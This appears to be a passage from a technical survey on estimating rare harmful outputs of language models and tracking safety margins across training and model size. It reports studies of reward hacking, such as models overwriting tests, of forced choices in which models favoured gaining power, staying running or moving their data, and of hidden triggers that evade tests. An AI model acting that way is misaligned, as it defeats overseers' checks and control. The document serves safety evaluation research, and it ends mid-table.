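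In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated sampling reveals. They gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, sending each request once at temperature 0 and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.

| Model | Harmful reply at temperature zero | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
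| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of these models would pass at least 98% of the items in an ordinary test, yet they differ greatly in how often a persistent user would get a harmful reply. The ranking can also change with the number of samples. At first, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B did, but after about 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more.

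The judge model may have mislabeled some safe replies as harmful. If it did so for one safe reply in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 samples per request. Olmo's 17.9% failure rate implies that the judge mislabeled at most about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's safe replies, if errors are equally likely on every request. The judge may have made more errors on other models' replies.

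Small risks also build up over a conversation. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, points out that the chance of at least one unsafe reply can be as high as the sum of the chances at each turn. A model with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per turn could therefore have a risk of up to 5% over 50 turns.

### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries can both get a refusal in the test even if their elicitation probabilities are 1% and 0.0001%. Most of the danger in use comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they estimate how high the highest will be among many more queries than were tested.

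For a query with elicitation probability $p$, the elicitation score is

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

When $p$ is small and every other reply is safe, the inner part, $-\log p$, is close to the margin between all safe and all unsafe replies, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. At a $p$ of 1%, $-\log p$ is 4.61 nats and the margin is 4.60. A high score therefore means a small margin in favour of safety.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values, describes a few shapes that the upper tail of a distribution can take. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, which makes the tail a straight line. If a share $1/n$ of queries has a score of at least $\psi$, then

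$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

for high enough scores. They estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then follow the line to much larger values of $n$. With invented numbers, a forecast could look like this:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | $-\log p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.61 | −1.53 |
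| 10,000 | 10% | 2.30 | −0.83 |
| 100,000 | 32% | 1.15 | −0.14 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.69 to the score, which halves $-\log p$. A tester whose riskiest query out of 1,000 had a 1% chance of getting an unsafe reply could predict that the riskiest out of 100,000 would get one about a third of the time.

To test such forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they used the log-probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a key word in it, to stand in for the probability of any harmful answer. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, making forecasts from small samples of queries and checking them against samples of up to 90,000.

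When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the range of sample sizes tested, forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give developers false reassurance. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if the 72% refers to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

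The comparison with a simpler method is the part most relevant to margins. The simpler method fitted a normal curve using the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, then estimated the tail from that curve. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
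| Risk of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The normal curve did far worse on the two forecasts of shares, which were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. The mean margin has the same weakness, so testers who want to predict rare failures should look at the lowest margins.

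The last row comes from forced choices between two actions, one of which gave the model more power, kept it running, or moved its data elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt and made forecasts only when no prompt in the test had raised the probability of the misaligned action above one half. At temperature zero, the pass rate in those tests was 100%, so it alone gave no warning of the later failures.

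This is good evidence that graded scores can predict failures that a pass rate misses, but it isn't yet early warning in the sense of the test above, because the model stays the same and only the number of queries grows. The forecasts also depend on later queries resembling the test queries, which they may not if users change their approach when a model refuses. The researchers suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use to measure how close a model is to failing, but they did not test this.

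The forecasts were also fairly accurate when they did not rely on a fixed answer. In a check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those that contained the key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. They were less reliable for practical decisions. Using forecasts to choose which of two models would find a riskier query for the same cost gave the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the same model.

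### Other estimates of rare failures

Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of a single request without waiting for the original model to fail. They sample from a less safe version of the model, in which harmful replies are common, and correct for the difference:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives harmful replies by sampling from a less safe model. It weights each reply that a judge considers harmful by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the less safe model are harmful, and each is a thousand times less probable under the original. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 replies from the original model would usually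 see no harmful ones. Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10–20 times fewer samples.

The method works well only if the less safe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the less safe version seldom writes the harmful replies that the original is most likely to write, most estimates will be too low.

Interpolation relies on a similar assumption. The tester mixes the logits of the two models at every token and measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request. Suppose it complies 10% of the time when the original has 40% of the weight, 1% at 60% and 0.1% at 80%. On a logarithmic scale these points form a straight line, which the tester can extend to estimate that the original alone would comply 0.01% of the time, without having to observe such a rare event. However, the line may not stay straight, and a failure peculiar to the original model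 would not follow it.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt, rather than estimating that probability. Their program searches the tree of possible replies, which branches at each token. When it finds a harmful partial reply, it adds that partial reply's probability to a running total, because every continuation also counts as harmful. The program explores only a small part of the tree, so the total can never exceed the true probability.

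The proven lower bounds are often tiny. For one prompt given to Phi-4 at temperature 1, the lower bound was about 2 in 100 trillion, and the upper bound, which still came from ordinary sampling, was 26%. The true probability could be 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. A lower bound can prove that a model is capable of a harmful reply, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that the model is safe.

| Method | Main assumption | What it requires |
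|---|---|---|
| Line through the highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | The tail has the Gumbel shape, and later queries resemble the test | Log-probabilities of a fixed answer, or hundreds of samples per query |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The less safe version shares the original's failures | Model weights, a judge, and about 500–1,000 samples per request |
| Interpolation | The logarithm of the compliance rate changes in a straight line | Logits of both models, a judge, and samples at several mixtures |
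| Proven lower bound (Nazeri and colleagues) | A harmful partial reply stays harmful | Model weights, a rule for harm, and about an hour per experiment on a high-end GPU |

All four start from particular prompts, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording, so a margin measured on a single wording would have been badly misleading. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst risk among the other 70%, but the split was random, so many requests in the 70% were rewordings of ones in the 30%.

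Extrapolating from tails can also easily produce false findings. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the tail index, which measures how slowly a tail fades, distinguishes otherwise similar models. He compared the toxicity scores of four models' replies to 30,000 prompts each. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

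Two other apparent findings disappeared. The tails of the toxicity scores looked heavy because scores piled up near their upper limit of 1, but this effect went away when Zhou converted the scores to log-odds. After the conversion, one pair of models seemed to differ, but only when he defined the tail as the top 3% of scores and not at nearby cut-offs.

None of the six pairs of models passed all of the checks. This is weak evidence that tail shape is uninformative, because only one pair had averages and tail sizes close enough for a proper comparison. That pair's tail indices differed by 0.095, just below the preset minimum of 0.10, and the checks would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time.

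By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 in the tail index takes at least 1,570 observations from each model's tail. Jones and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming a Gumbel shape instead of estimating the shape, but ten scores are far too few to check that assumption. The tail indices in Zhou's data were close to zero after the correction, as the Gumbel shape requires. This is mildly reassuring, although he measured toxicity, not elicitation probabilities.

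### Tracking a model through training

Early warning would be especially valuable during reinforcement learning, where models sometimes learn to earn reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. This is called reward hacking. For example, a model might overwrite the tests meant to check its code.

Researchers at EleutherAI tested whether log-probabilities give early warning of cheating. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on solutions that cheat on coding problems and trained control models on other data. They then tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which kinds of cheating would eventually appear in more than 10% of a model's replies. There were 16 cases, each a kind of cheating in one model, and six crossed the 10% threshold. The researchers used each indicator's slope over the early checkpoints as its prediction.

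One indicator was the log-probability of prewritten cheating solutions. The others used importance sampling, in which the researchers inserted the opening of a chain of reasoning that leads to cheating, recorded how often the model then cheated, and weighted the result by how likely the model was to write that opening itself. Guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5.

| Indicator | AUC, first two checkpoints | AUC, first three checkpoints |
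|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of prewritten cheating solutions | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Importance sampling, openings from a related model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Importance sampling, openings from an unrelated model | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling, openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The log-probability of a fixed unsafe text, which is half of an ordinary margin, was useless here. The prewritten solutions came straight after the prompt, whereas the model normally reasons first. Importance sampling with natural-looking openings did very well and gave useful advance warning. The third checkpoint came at about step 14, and the trained model's overall cheating rate passed 10% between steps 44 and 76.

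EleutherAI acknowledges that the perfect score comes from an easy task. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that nobody had trained to cheat, so an indicator could do well just by distinguishing between models. The training also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

The published results also don't show how well the observed rate of cheating would have predicted the outcome, which is the most important comparison for early warning. That rate was already rising, from 0.03% at step 1 to 0.3% at step 6 and 0.45% at step 15, so a tester who only counted cheating replies in thousands of samples might have made the same predictions.

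Only the trend in the estimates was informative early in training, when the estimates themselves were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Most of the early cheating looked accidental. Of 56 cheating replies at step 15, 62.5% contained no reasoning about exploits, compared with 16.7% of 192 replies at step 44. The inserted openings were all about exploits, so the estimates missed the more common kind of early cheating, which involved no such reasoning.

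*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied actual reinforcement learning and defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled replies hack. Across 325 training runs on coding problems, a higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. The same starting model could reach onset at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of replies sampled per problem. A margin measured before training would have the same limitation, since it can't reflect choices the developer hasn't made yet.

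To account for these choices, Deng and colleagues built a simulator. For each problem, it tracks the log-odds of a correct reply and of a hack, each relative to any other reply, and updates them after every simulated training step. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted onset for eight training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Prediction from | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
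|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator did better than repeating the real training five times. It also helped the researchers choose problem orders that delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. Its graded quantities came from counting sampled replies, not from token probabilities, so this is evidence for tracking log-odds over time but not for any particular margin. The target runs used the same pool of problems as the runs that trained the simulator, and the simulator can predict only kinds of hacking that a detector already recognises.

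Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely, is less helpful on this question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared misalignment on unrelated questions with the loss on the training data. In most cases misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, but this correlation doesn't show that the loss gives early warning. In some runs the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, after which it could not have given any further warning.

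*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for signals in the training process, such as the size of the updates to the model. None reliably coincided with changes in behaviour. The paper also reports that a misaligned model seemed to recover almost as soon as it was fine-tuned on a few good examples, mostly because the good and bad examples had responses of different lengths. Response length also affects margins, so a margin might have shown the same false recovery.

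Margins can give early warning within a single reply. Park and colleagues used them to partly separate safe replies from harmful ones by the first five tokens. In their Llama model, the margin usually moved one token before a measure of refusal based on the model's internal activations. A monitor could use this to stop a harmful reply early, but a developer couldn't use it to predict whether the next version of the model will be less safe.

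### Detecting silent changes

Companies sometimes change the model behind a service without telling its users. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that log-probabilities can reveal this very cheaply. Their method sends the single letter "x" as a prompt and asks for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because services process requests in batches and on different hardware. The method therefore repeats the request ten times for each of two dates and averages the log-probability of each token. The test statistic is

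$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ on each date. To judge whether $S$ is unusually large, the method shuffles the 20 results between the two dates many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or removing weights. They then measured how well three methods distinguished altered models from unaltered ones:

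| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | \$0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | \$332 |
| Comparison of written replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | \$146 |

This is the closest published result to a direct comparison between a graded indicator and a pass rate. The two best methods have overlapping intervals, so the overall advantage in detection is uncertain, but the log-probabilities are over 2,000 times cheaper. They were also better at detecting the smallest changes. Log-probabilities reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions were reliable only once one in 16 had been removed. Log-probabilities could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though all the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a lighter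 form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

This result is encouraging for early warning about safety because fine-tuning detectably shifted the log-probabilities. It is also awkward because the training data were everyday conversations with a chatbot, which nobody would consider dangerous. Refusal margins may be just as sensitive to harmless updates, which could remove their advantage in the fair test. Chauvin and colleagues did not measure how far harmless training would move a refusal margin, and a detectable shift can still be very small.

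They also checked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Their alarm required $S$ to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and it flagged 37 suspected changes. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the providers did not confirm or deny any particular change. At least one alarm probably had a trivial cause, since the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

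A change in the statistic doesn't show whether a model has become safer or less safe, so it works best as a quick check that triggers a proper safety test. Unlike audits that compare a model's pattern of passes and fails over time, it needs no safety test items. In late 2025, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned log-probabilities.

### Failures that a margin would miss

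In the earlier example of requests in a neglected language, the failure rate doubled while the mean margin barely changed. In such cases, the pass rate gives better warning unless the tester also tracks the lowest few per cent of margins. Forecasts based on the riskiest queries take a similar approach.

A model may also start to fail in words the tester did not anticipate. Some of the harmful replies Nazeri and colleagues found began by warning that the activity was illegal, then gave the information anyway. A margin between "I can't help with that" and "Sure" would not detect a shift towards such replies, but a judge who reads the whole reply could.

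*TRACE* proves that a whole-response margin, measured relative to a reference model, can grow without limit while a later step towards harm in the response stays as probable as before. Suppose the reference model starts an unsafe reply half the time, and training lowers this probability to $\delta$. The margin relative to the reference is then at least $-\log(2\delta)$, which is 6.2 nats if $\delta$ is 1 in 1,000 and 13.1 nats if it is 1 in a million. If the trained model still finishes the unsafe reply 90% of the time once it has started, an attacker who can supply the first words will succeed 90% of the time at either value of $\delta$.

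Margins and pass rates can both look normal if a model has been trained to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears and no test item contains that phrase. A check on unrelated log-probabilities might still reveal that the model has changed, because fine-tuning usually alters the whole network a little. This method works only if the tester has records from before the change. Chauvin and colleagues list hidden triggers among the changes they hope to detect with it, but they did not test one.

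## Why margins may not grow with model size

Developers often replace a model with a larger one, so anyone comparing the two models' margins needs to know how size alone affects them. The most direct measurements show margins growing with model size. But there are several reasons why this growth might stop or never appear, and some related measurements stay flat or worsen as models get larger.

### Measurements across sizes

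Li scored base and post-trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on the same 5,120 pairs of responses. The margins below are in nats per token.

| Parameters | Base: agreement | Base: mean margin | Post-trained: agreement | Post-trained: mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 0.09 | 62.5% | 0.12 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.14 | 67.2% | 0.16 |
| 3 billion | 69.3% | 0.16 | 72.3% | 0.27 |
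| 7 billion | 72.6% | 0.20 | 77.1% | 0.35 |

Both measures rose with each increase in model size. The base models' mean margin grew by 0.11 nats per token from the smallest model to the largest, which would be 11 nats over a pair of 100-token responses.

This is limited evidence about safety because the pairs also cover code and other subjects. Agreement was lower on the pairs about refusals and safety. Li breaks down agreement by subject but not the mean margin, so the growth may have come mostly from the other pairs. A short literature search found no other published series of margins by model size that includes safety items.

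Researchers have more often compared log-probabilities across sizes to measure social bias. They take a sentence that states a stereotype and one that reverses it, then count how often a model gives the stereotype the higher probability. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) found that larger models favoured stereotypes more often. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), the strength of models' bias correlated significantly with parameter count in nine of 15 combinations of benchmark and type of bias when models compared two social groups directly, but in only one when they judged each group in isolation. Such comparisons are also fragile, because rewriting a stereotype with a different attribute can produce logically inconsistent preferences (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, *The Missing Minimal Pair*, 2026).

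Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on questions with two answers, using the log-probabilities of the answer letters. The trend depended on the risk:

| Unwanted answer | Trend from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with an opinion the user has stated | Rose from 61% to 96% |
| Choosing a false answer | Fell from 53% to 12% |
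| Choosing a risky answer about power, survival or similar | Stayed between 37% and 48% |

These are rates, so the margins could have changed even where the rate stayed flat. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports another nearly flat rate. Across 18 open models, larger ones produced more workable plans, but their "safety intention", roughly the share of workable plans that were safe, hardly changed.

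### The margin in the training text

A base model learns to predict text, so the text itself limits how large its margins should be. Suppose that after a certain prompt, a share $q$ of the training text continues safely and the rest continues unsafely. If a model gives the safe continuation a probability of $p$, its average loss on this prompt is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The derivative is zero when $p = q$, so a model that fits the data perfectly has a margin of

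$$M = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If text in the data continues safely nine times in ten, the log-probability margin between safe and unsafe continuations would be log 9, or 2.2 nats, for any model that fits the data perfectly, whatever its size.

The argument implies flat margins only among models that already fit the data well. A small model that assigns 70% probability to the safe continuation has a margin of 0.85 nats, and a better-fitting one that assigns 85% has a margin of 1.73. Margins in Li's base models may still be rising because the fit is improving. If a small model is overconfident instead, improving the fit will lower its margin.

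In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar plateau over the course of training. They measured stereotype preferences at 92 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The preferences rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable. The same pattern appeared in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models and in Pythia 1B, which is from another model family. Preferences also tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text, even after they controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This fits the idea that models learn the associations in their data and then stop. However, a plateau over training time may not resemble a plateau over model size.

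An older experiment varied both size and data. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, at four sizes from 11 to 110 million parameters. One of their measures was a margin between pronouns for each occupation:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{she} \mid \text{occupation})}{P(\text{she})} - \log\frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{occupation})}{P(\text{he})}$$

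Ali and colleagues found that larger models trained on Wikipedia showed more gender stereotyping, and that larger models trained on Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web, completed sentences about social groups more negatively. Wikipedia's articles about occupations had more male pronouns, and Common Crawl had more negative sentiment about the groups, so greater size seems to have strengthened patterns already in the data. These models were tiny, so the study can't show whether the effect levels off at larger sizes.

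The weakest premise is that all models distinguish between prompts equally well, since a larger model may detect differences that a smaller one misses. Suppose half of the prompts in the data continue safely 99% of the time and the other half 81%, for an average of 90%. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds has a margin of 2.2 nats on both. A model that can has margins of 4.6 nats on the first kind and 1.5 on the second, for a mean of 3.0. Better discrimination can therefore increase the mean margin without any change in the data.

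A researcher could test the explanation by training models of several sizes on the same text and counting how often each continuation follows a fixed prompt in that text. If margins kept growing past the log-odds in the text, the explanation would be wrong for that prompt. The test is feasible for common phrases, such as the word-order pairs discussed earlier, but exact refusals and bomb recipes are too rare in web text to count reliably. The explanation applies only to base models, because post-training is designed to move the margin away from the log-odds in the text.

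### When both continuations become more probable

Larger models are better at predicting almost any fluent text, including harmful text. Suppose a small model gives a refusal a log-probability of −40 and a harmful reply −43, and a larger model gives them −30 and −33. Both texts are about 22,000 times more probable under the larger model, but the margin between them is still 3 nats.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked the probabilities that five families of models gave to right and wrong answers on ordinary multiple-choice tests. Both usually rose with training compute, and they tended to rise together. But among cases where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers still varied by many orders of magnitude.

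The whole-sequence margin stays exactly the same only if both texts gain the same total number of nats. An equal gain per token isn't enough if their lengths differ. If a refusal has 20 tokens, a harmful reply has 10, and a larger model predicts every token 0.3 nats better, the refusal gains 6 nats and the harmful reply gains 3. The whole-sequence margin then grows by 3 nats only because the refusal is longer, while the length-normalised margin doesn't change.

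Recording the two log-probabilities separately would show whether this explanation is right. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies models that misbehave widely after narrow training, does this with continuations of equal length. Where it has both log-probabilities, it reports the misaligned one directly and keeps the aligned one as a reference, on the grounds that aligned continuations can become more or less probable for reasons unrelated to misalignment. If larger models consistently gave safe continuations more probability and unsafe ones less, shared gains in fluency could not be the main influence on the margin.

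### What post-training adds

Many post-training methods reward good replies but penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference model. For one prompt, they try to find the probabilities $P(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y P(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model. Because the probabilities have to sum to 1, the maximum requires the derivative with respect to each $P(y)$ to equal the same constant $\lambda$:

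$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{P(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \lambda$$

Solving for the log-probability gives

$$\log P(y) = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every reply, so it disappears when we subtract the unsafe reply from the safe one:

$$M = M_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(y_s) - r(y_u)}{\beta}$$

With a reward gap of 0.5 and a penalty weight of 0.1, training adds 5 nats to the margin. If the reference model's margin for the refusal was already 2 nats, the trained model's margin is 7. Model size doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the trained model's margin only through the reference margin, the rewards or the penalty weight that the developer chooses.

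*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) extends the formula to safety by subtracting a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe reply, which adds $C/\beta$ to the margin between a safe reply and an unsafe one. For example, if people rated a harmful reply as more helpful than a refusal by 0.3, a penalty of 0.8 would turn that into a gap of 0.5 in favour of the refusal. That gap again adds 5 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1.

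In practice, training does not reach this optimum. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested models trained on human preferences and found that most gave the preferred response a higher likelihood in fewer than 60% of pairs. Perfect optimisation would have ranked considerably more pairs correctly. The paper attributes the gap to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which it finds poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model.

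How far training falls short of the optimum may also depend on model size. In Li's results, the post-trained margins exceed the base margins by 0.02, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.15 nats per token, from the smallest model to the largest. If the reward gap and penalty were fixed and training reached the optimum, the gain would be about the same at every size. This isn't a clean test, because Li's pairs were not the ones used in training and the developer may have trained the sizes differently.

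*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied the same training recipe to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With standard DPO, the larger models were much less safe. A version of DPO that introduced the training examples in stages kept harmful replies at 2–8% on unfamiliar prompts, and its advantage over standard DPO widened with model size, from 1.6 percentage points to 13 and then 29. The experiment used one random seed and the paper does not report margins, but the results suggest that the same training can have very different effects at different model sizes.

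Canale's training experiments had the opposite result. He fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 models until they gave risky answers to at most 5% of the questions about dispositions. Each tenfold increase in model size reduced the number of examples needed by about 70%, although the reduction seemed to be smaller among the larger models. His method had no penalty like the one in the formula.

A fair test of the formula would involve training models of several sizes with the same rewards and penalty weight until their margins stopped changing. If the margin's gain over the reference model still grew with size, the formula would be missing something important about real training.

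### Irregular changes in particular answers

Schaeffer and colleagues' main finding was that comparing a right answer with specific wrong ones makes progress harder to predict. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and models' scores. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. This fell to about 40% of questions when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the listed answers, and accuracy was even less predictable.

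If the correct option in a four-option question has a probability of 0.4, its margin over the most likely wrong option depends on how the remaining 0.6 is divided. If each wrong option has 0.2, the margin is 0.69 nats. If one wrong option has all 0.6, the margin is −0.41 nats. A researcher therefore can't predict how the margin will change with scale just from how the probability of the correct answer improves. Safety margins have the same weakness, because they depend on the log-probability of one particular unsafe reply.

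Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these irregular shifts in the probabilities of wrong answers don't average out over a benchmark, but their argument is about accuracy and other non-linear scores. A mean log-probability margin is the mean log-probability of the safe replies minus that of the unsafe ones, so independent shifts on different prompts tend to cancel. The shifts are a good reason to distrust a trend on a few items, but they don't explain why the mean margin over a large test would stay flat.

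Nobody seems to have checked whether, on most prompts, the log-probabilities of unsafe replies follow compute as closely as those of safe replies. If they do, this explanation would not hold for safety tests.

The 2024 study suggested that researchers model each wrong answer separately. Later work has partly avoided the problem instead. Truong and colleagues found that trait scores rose steadily with compute, but they used the probability of the correct answer adjusted only for its length, not for the competing answers, so their result doesn't show that the wrong answers have become predictable.

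### Easy and hard items that cancel out

A mean margin can also stay flat while the margins on individual items move in opposite directions. If the margins on half of a test's items rise from 3 nats to 4 and those on the other half fall from −1 to −2, the mean stays at 1 nat and the pass rate stays at 50%.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared the results of 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a knowledge test, after sorting the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training compute increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. These trends roughly offset each other among the smaller models, so overall performance barely changed until performance on easy questions began to rise for the second time.

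One of the hard questions is about which way heat doesn't flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave it an average probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question left out "doesn't". A model has to be capable enough to recognise the familiar fact before it can make this mistake, and more capable than that to avoid it.

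Something similar could happen with a harmful request written in a simple code. A small model can't read it, so it has no particular tendency to comply. A medium-sized model decodes and answers it, while a larger one also recognises that the request is harmful.

Part of the pattern Wu and Lo found may come from their method. They defined difficulty by how the smaller models performed, then plotted those same models' results. Very weak models guess, so they score about the same on every question. If slightly better models happen to score above chance on some questions and below it on others, sorting the questions by the models' average scores will produce one group on which scores rise with model size and another on which they fall. Using separate models to set the difficulty levels would avoid this.

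Later results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, are also consistent with a trend that reverses as models grow. In 2021 the larger models did worse, but in Canale's study the rate of false answers fell from 53% to 12% as size increased. The studies used different models and formats, and Canale did not check whether the questions, which have been public for years, were in the models' training data. Still, extrapolating the 2021 trend would have predicted the opposite of Canale's result.

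Plotting the margins against model size for each group of items would show whether increases in some groups cancel decreases in others. If the margins were flat in every group, the flat mean would have to have another cause.

### The case that larger models are more decisive

*Utility Engineering* (2025) is probably the strongest evidence for growing margins. It asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more confidently and more consistently across different wordings. Their preferences were also less often circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), with the probability of a cycle falling below 1% in the largest models. A single scale of value fitted to each model's choices also predicted those choices more accurately for larger models.

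Larger logits could explain some of this without any change in how a model ranks outcomes. For example, three outcomes might have values of 0, 1 and 2, with the log-odds of choosing one over another equal to the difference in their values. If a model chooses between each pair at random with these odds, the probability of a cycle is 13%. Tripling the values triples every margin and reduces this probability to 0.4% without changing the order of the outcomes.

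The accuracy of the fitted scale is better evidence of a real change, because *Utility Engineering* measured it using only the direction of each preference. But a preference that is consistent in one setting may differ in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which developers deploy a model changes how it ranks countries, so a large margin in a forced choice without that context may not persist in an actual product.

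### Real growth or sharper logits

Li's results make it possible to roughly separate the two. With 5,120 pairs, the standard deviation of the margins is about 36.5 times the half-width of the 95% interval around their mean. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation removes any change of scale.

| Parameters | Base: spread | Base: mean ÷ spread | Post-trained: spread | Post-trained: mean ÷ spread |
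|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 3 billion | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
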